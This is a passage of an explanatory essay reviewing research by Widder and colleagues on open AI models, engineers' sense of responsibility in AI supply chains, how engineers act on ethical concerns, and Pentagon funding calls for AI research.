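DeepSeek's work with Huawei is the hardest case to classify. In December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run one of its models on Huawei's Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that these chips already handle substantial live traffic, starting a typical answer in 277 milliseconds. Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026) notes that developers had mostly tuned such software for Nvidia's CUDA, which made it expensive to switch to other chips. Anyone may now reuse DeepSeek's code, although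 an expert quoted in the Chinese newspaper report *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (科技日报, 2026) says that parts of the full online service remain unpublished.

Here openness does loosen one company's hold on a scarce resource, which is what a critic of Widder and colleagues needs to show. But it could do so only because Huawei had chips to offer, and Huawei is the most obvious winner. Customers would be better off choosing between two suppliers than depending on one, although both suppliers are giant companies.

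The supply of open models also depends on decisions that users don't control. Alibaba built much of its reputation in AI on open-weight Qwen models. Bloomberg reported that the company launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, in November 2026 without releasing the weights.

### The essay on the AI bubble

In their 2024 essay *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, Widder and the historian of technology Mar Hicks argued that excitement about generative AI was already fading and that the damage it had done would last.

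The deflation they described did not continue. Investment in data centres and Anthropic's revenue both kept growing. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% closed ones. Models also quickly became more capable. Mozilla cites tests in which one of Anthropic's models had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 12 hours.

Their scepticism about the economic benefits has held up better. Economy-wide productivity gains are still small and disputed, and heavy spending doesn't prove that investors will get their money back. A crash could still come. But the essay wrongly treated falling enthusiasm in 2024 as the start of a lasting decline.

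## Why do the people who build AI have so little say over its use?

Widder's interviews suggest that most AI engineers have little influence over how their work is used, even though companies need their skills and pay them well. Many don't think it is their job to have more. The volunteers behind the deepfake program could point to a licence that left them no control, but engineers at ordinary companies gave different reasons for feeling just as helpless.

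### Someone else's part of the chain

Many companies now ask engineers to fill in ethics checklists about the harm a system might do. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), Widder and Dawn Nafus of Intel Labs looked at whether engineers are in a position to answer them. They interviewed 27 people who worked on AI at eight companies, three universities and six open source projects. The interviewees readily agreed that AI could do harm, but usually thought somebody earlier or later in the supply chain should deal with it.

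Suppose a power station wants cameras that can spot intruders. A university group publishes the method, an open source project turns it into a trained model, and a contractor trains that model further on the station's own footage. None of them needs to know much about the others. Programmers have worked this way since the 1970s and call it modularity. They split a large program into parts that others can use knowing only what goes in and what comes out, so many people can work at once. Widder and Nafus argue that engineers who work this way also learn to treat everything outside their own part, including the people the finished system affects, as outside their job.

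One interviewee near the start of the chain compared their work to selling pipe-making equipment to somebody who makes pipe and turns it into gun barrels. "I don't know how I stop [harm]," the interviewee said, "because I didn't make the gun."

Further along, an engineer had built a demonstration of machine translation from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because others had made it, and he left responsibility for any bias in the translations to the client who would deploy the service. A technical lead still closer to the users worked for a company that made virtual reality training for defence clients. He was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers, since this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

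The division of labour inside companies had a similar effect. One engineer did no work on responsible AI because he had no working hours set aside for it. At another company, engineers filled in the ethics assessments, although a colleague who talked to customers thought he might have more to contribute. Some teams had contractors write model cards, short documents about what a model is for and where it fails. A student building software to detect cancer did not know how the X-ray machine had produced his images.

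Growth made this harder. One interviewee knew every current client but expected to lose track of them if the product ever had 10,000. Others treated growth as a reason to postpone dealing with ethics, and one feared the company would lose sales if it raised ethics with every customer.

Widder and Nafus accept the engineers' point that someone who writes a general method for improving models can't foresee all its uses, and that a company in which everybody checked everything would finish very little. But they object to the conclusion that an engineer who can't control everything is responsible only for the code.

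Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, give a nearly opposite account, in which AI supply chains lack the modularity that would let people isolate and correct a failure. Both accounts could be right, because companies divide the work as if the parts were separate, but a bias in the training data can pass into every product built on the model. If so, modularity narrows what engineers feel responsible for without containing the faults.

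The 27 interviews show how engineers reason, but they can't be used to estimate how many reason this way. Widder and Nafus recruited the interviewees through public email addresses, their own contacts, paid services and recommendations, and all but one were men.

### Located accountability

The two take their remedy from Lucy Suchman, a scholar of technology at Lancaster University. In her idea of located accountability, responsibility starts from a person's own position and working relations, and does not require a view of the whole. An engineer would start with things he can find out, such as who supplied a component, who will receive his work and what that person ought to know about it, rather than try to imagine every use of a system, as a checklist may require.

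This is more realistic than it may sound, because Widder and Nafus found that engineers still had many ties to the people affected. A team making a body scanner tried it on themselves and talked about how it felt. One company cancelled a contract after the press reported how the customer was using its software. An engineer working on a general-purpose framework struggled to answer when people asked whether AI work meant helping drones to kill.

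Another company offered its framework both as open source and as a download for anyone who registered an email address. An interviewee there preferred registration because the company then knew who its users were. An anonymous download removes one of the few links between an engineer and a user, though people debating open models seldom count this as a drawback of openness.

One engineer looked through footage that a client had supplied for what it called "object tracking" and saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised that the software could report a resting worker as doing nothing. Her team quietly refused the work by keeping it low priority until the client withdrew. They might not have done so if she had never watched the videos.

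Widder and Nafus suggest three ways to improve matters, depending on how much modularity people are willing to give up:

- **Keep it.** Each person adds what they know to a model card that travels with the model from one company to the next. Companies could adopt this easily, but lawmakers would still have to handle any harm that fell outside everyone's part.
- **Strengthen the links between parts.** Customers question their suppliers, as buyers of physical goods often do, about whether people consented to the use of their data and what the data labellers earned. Contracts can then hold suppliers to their answers. This makes misuse harder without preventing it, and the people harmed still have no guaranteed voice.
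- **Reject it.** Developers build software together with the people it will affect. One team spent 19 months in weekly meetings with community health workers in North Carolina, and another six months in biweekly ones, to produce a patient intake form. The result is more likely to suit its users, but the process is slow and does not scale.

The paper does not test any of these. Pressure from customers looks the most practical for a large company, because an engineer who is too busy for a checklist may still answer a buyer's question.

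### What engineers do about their concerns

An engineer who notices a problem and feels responsible for it still has to get somebody to act. In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues studied what happens then. Between May and August 2022, they asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on. They received 115 responses, mostly from North America and Europe, and interviewed 21 of the respondents. The respondents had been coding for 17 years on average.

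Earlier research had often begun with a principle such as fairness, but in this study people could raise whatever troubled them. The most common concern was military use, which 17 respondents described. Another 14 wrote about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance. Smaller numbers mentioned the environment, lost jobs or inequality.

Concerns were harder to resolve the more they threatened the employer's goals. One engineer reported an error in safety simulations for construction cranes, and his company investigated at once because there had been several well-publicised accidents. The same engineer objected to rounding the map coordinates of houses in a way that would have denied some owners insurance. He had been flooded himself, and proposed marking borderline cases for a further check. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. An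 engineer at a payday lender saw no point in complaining because he objected to the whole business.

Some people succeeded by keeping ethics out of the conversation. A researcher worried about surveillance persuaded his managers to drop software that would identify the people in a picture. He argued that the team was too small, and they settled for software that checks whether two pictures show the same person. Others refused outright. An engineer on hospital software would not rush out an update that could endanger patients. He told his manager to discipline or fire him, and management reconsidered.

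Some clients cancelled projects when a key engineer quit, but other companies hired a replacement. One respondent who had turned down a contract later thought it would have been more ethical to accept it and do a bad job.

Whether people could object depended partly on money. Respondents mentioned dependants, medical conditions and the cost of living, and one interviewee no longer needed the pay cheque after receiving a life insurance payment. Immigrants whose US visas depended on their jobs had to find new work quickly or leave the country if they lost those jobs. Friendly bosses could also make it harder to complain. Several people described anxiety or depression, and one was so upset by his assignment that he vomited in the car park before work. Hardly anyone mentioned unions, and one interviewee had tried to organise one alone.

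Widder and colleagues conclude that teaching engineers to spot ethical problems is not enough, because they also need the power, preferably collective, to get them fixed. That fits the people they studied, who had all already spotted a problem. But the study recruited people who had concerns, so it can't show how common such concerns are or how often objections succeed. Only one interviewee worked for a Big Tech company at the time. *Who Speaks for Ethics? (2025)*, an account of a later survey, adds the caution that many developers have signed non-disclosure agreements and may leave out whatever would embarrass an employer most.

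*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) fills some of the gaps with a larger survey. It covered 421 developers in and around Silicon Valley in mid-2024, 60% of them at firms with more than 1,000 employees. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 81% thought the chief executive's or founder's beliefs had at least a fair amount of influence on the company's products. Asked what they would do under pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by creating a security feature that could help someone watch citizens, 74% said they would still do so, and 26% said they would refuse or raise the matter with someone more senior.

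The 74% figure is hard to interpret because the question was hypothetical and the sample was not random. Many security features could help someone watch citizens, so a developer might agree to build one with a clear conscience. People also like to appear principled in surveys, which would make the real figure higher. Still, the answers are consistent with Widder's interviews, in which regret was common and refusal much less so.

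Engineers may also have less bargaining power now. In 2022, the man who quit over the insurance feature believed that software developers had a duty to be difficult about ethics because they could always find other work. Andrew Duca, who founded a tax software company, has since told IT Brew, a trade publication, that developers fear they might not find another job if they lost theirs.

### What the Pentagon asks researchers for

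University researchers usually have more freedom than company engineers to choose their problems, but someone has to pay for their work, and in AI that is often the US Department of Defense. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined how the department describes the research it wants. Carnegie Mellon University, where Widder took his doctorate and Sireesh Gururaja was based, got 42% of its research funding from the department. In their acknowledgements, they thank the university for its "enthusiastic institutional support for the military", which inspired the paper. Gururaja also thanks the military funders who partly support his work.

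The three researchers started with 46,175 grant calls from a public US government database, issued between late 2007 and late 2023. They kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department, then narrowed these to 7,187 by keeping only PDF files, which removed mostly budgets, worksheets and templates. They made the texts searchable, sorted passages by topic with a statistical model, and grouped calls with nearly identical titles to find programmes that the department repeats from year to year. They used the software to help decide what to read closely, and based their argument on that reading.

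Basic research is supposed to seek knowledge with no particular application in mind. In its 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, the US Department of Defense invited "blue sky" research but required a connection to long-term national security, and it hoped the programme would train students "for the defense workforce". The Army Research Office, in a call to historically Black colleges and universities, suggested that laser sensing could support "field artillery targeting". Researchers who want this funding have good reason to describe their work in military terms.

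Widder and colleagues call this process enlistment, meaning that funders and researchers draw each other into a shared agenda. For example, officials took up machine-learning techniques soon after academics made them popular. When officials revised a 2013 call for social science, they changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm then in fashion. Widder and colleagues also connect enlistment with the earlier interviews. A professor who thinks of her work as basic can leave its uses to others, much as an engineer can leave the uses of her work to whoever comes next in the supply chain.

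They identify a pattern they call "one small problem". Officials praise a method, mention something that prevents it from working in realistic conditions, and offer to fund a solution. This lets them use both past successes and past failures to justify new funding. In 2021, for example, officials praised the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, at games such as chess and Go, but questioned whether it would work on "problems of practical interest".

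In 2018 officials complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, and several calls ruled it out altogether. From about 2020 officials wrote as though its military use was inevitable, while still acknowledging serious weaknesses.

But a cancer charity might well use the same device, describing a promising drug, mentioning its main drawback and asking for proposals to overcome it. The military influence shows in which problems the department wants solved.

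The study ends with funding calls from DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for ambitious research. A search for "AI" returned 101 results from 2010 to 2023, and Widder and colleagues read those that referred directly to the battlefield. In 2010 DARPA wanted a camera for unmanned vehicles that could recognise actions and predict what would happen next. If a boy carrying an object approached a soldier, the system might expect him to hand it over. Widder and colleagues note that in a real conflict the soldier might shoot him. In 2020 the agency sought a way to estimate a person's emotions from a head-mounted camera that could not see the wearer's face. In a 2019 call, it asked more bluntly for technology to provide "increased lethality in an era of eroding dominance".

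That last call was clearly for applied research. The camera is better evidence for the argument, because only a year earlier a basic research programme had asked for machine vision modelled on primate eyesight. But a camera, an emotion detector and a network of weapons raise quite different problems. *Stop Saying “AI” (2026)* argues that most critiques of military AI overlook such differences by treating "AI" as one thing.

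A larger limitation is that the calls show what the department hoped to buy, but not which proposals won, what the researchers went on to do, or whether any of their work reached a weapon. A mathematician might mention the battlefield in a proposal and then do the work she had already planned. Widder and colleagues call their analysis "indicative" and say that studying the contracts would deepen it. They also did not interview grant holders for this paper, so they have less evidence of how the "basic" label affects researchers' consciences than of what officials wanted.

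### The case for taking the money

The department's own defence comes from Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research and gave his name to the fellowship. He compared basic research to building a fund that every practical use of knowledge must draw on. Many of those uses have been civilian, including the internet, which grew out of a network that DARPA's predecessor funded. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2023), defence money has driven the growth of social science since the First World War and benefited research, but has also attracted decades of criticism. By default, Carnegie Mellon requires that academics be free to publish military-funded research, so anyone can use the results.

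People who think a democracy needs a capable army may also see nothing wrong with helping it. In *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”*, Suchman agrees that there are valid reasons for armed forces to exist, but she wants money moved from algorithmic warfare to de-escalation and negotiated settlements.

The freedom to publish is a benefit but, as with open model weights, few of those who can use the result have the Defense Department's means to build on it. In 2022, less than 10% of the department's research and development spending went to basic and applied research, and most of the rest went to prototypes, components and working systems. Basic research received about a third as much as applied research, or less than 2.5% of the total.

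In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), who work on AI in Montreal, accept the study's conclusions and consider what researchers should do about them. They use the scholar Michael Rothberg's term "implicated subject" for someone who contributes to or benefits from a harm without controlling it. They advise colleagues to refuse military money where they can and to seek civilian grants, but recognise that refusing is riskier for junior researchers and foreign students.

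They also report that the potential value of the department's AI-related spending rose sixteenfold between 2022 and 2023, to $4.3 billion. Widder and colleagues had reported that defence spending on AI nearly tripled, but the two figures probably measure different things, since a contract's potential value can include money the department never spends.

Tracing military funding for AI is unlikely to get easier. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force and has ordered faster but riskier ways of buying technology. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, complains that the public lacks even basic information about the kinds of AI system the Pentagon is adopting.

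Collective protest has sometimes worked where individual objections failed. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia credit a workers' campaign with helping to get Microsoft to reduce its ties with the Israeli military. In 2018 Google employees pressed the company not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. The Pentagon continued Maven without Google, and it became a central project for the military contractor Palantir.
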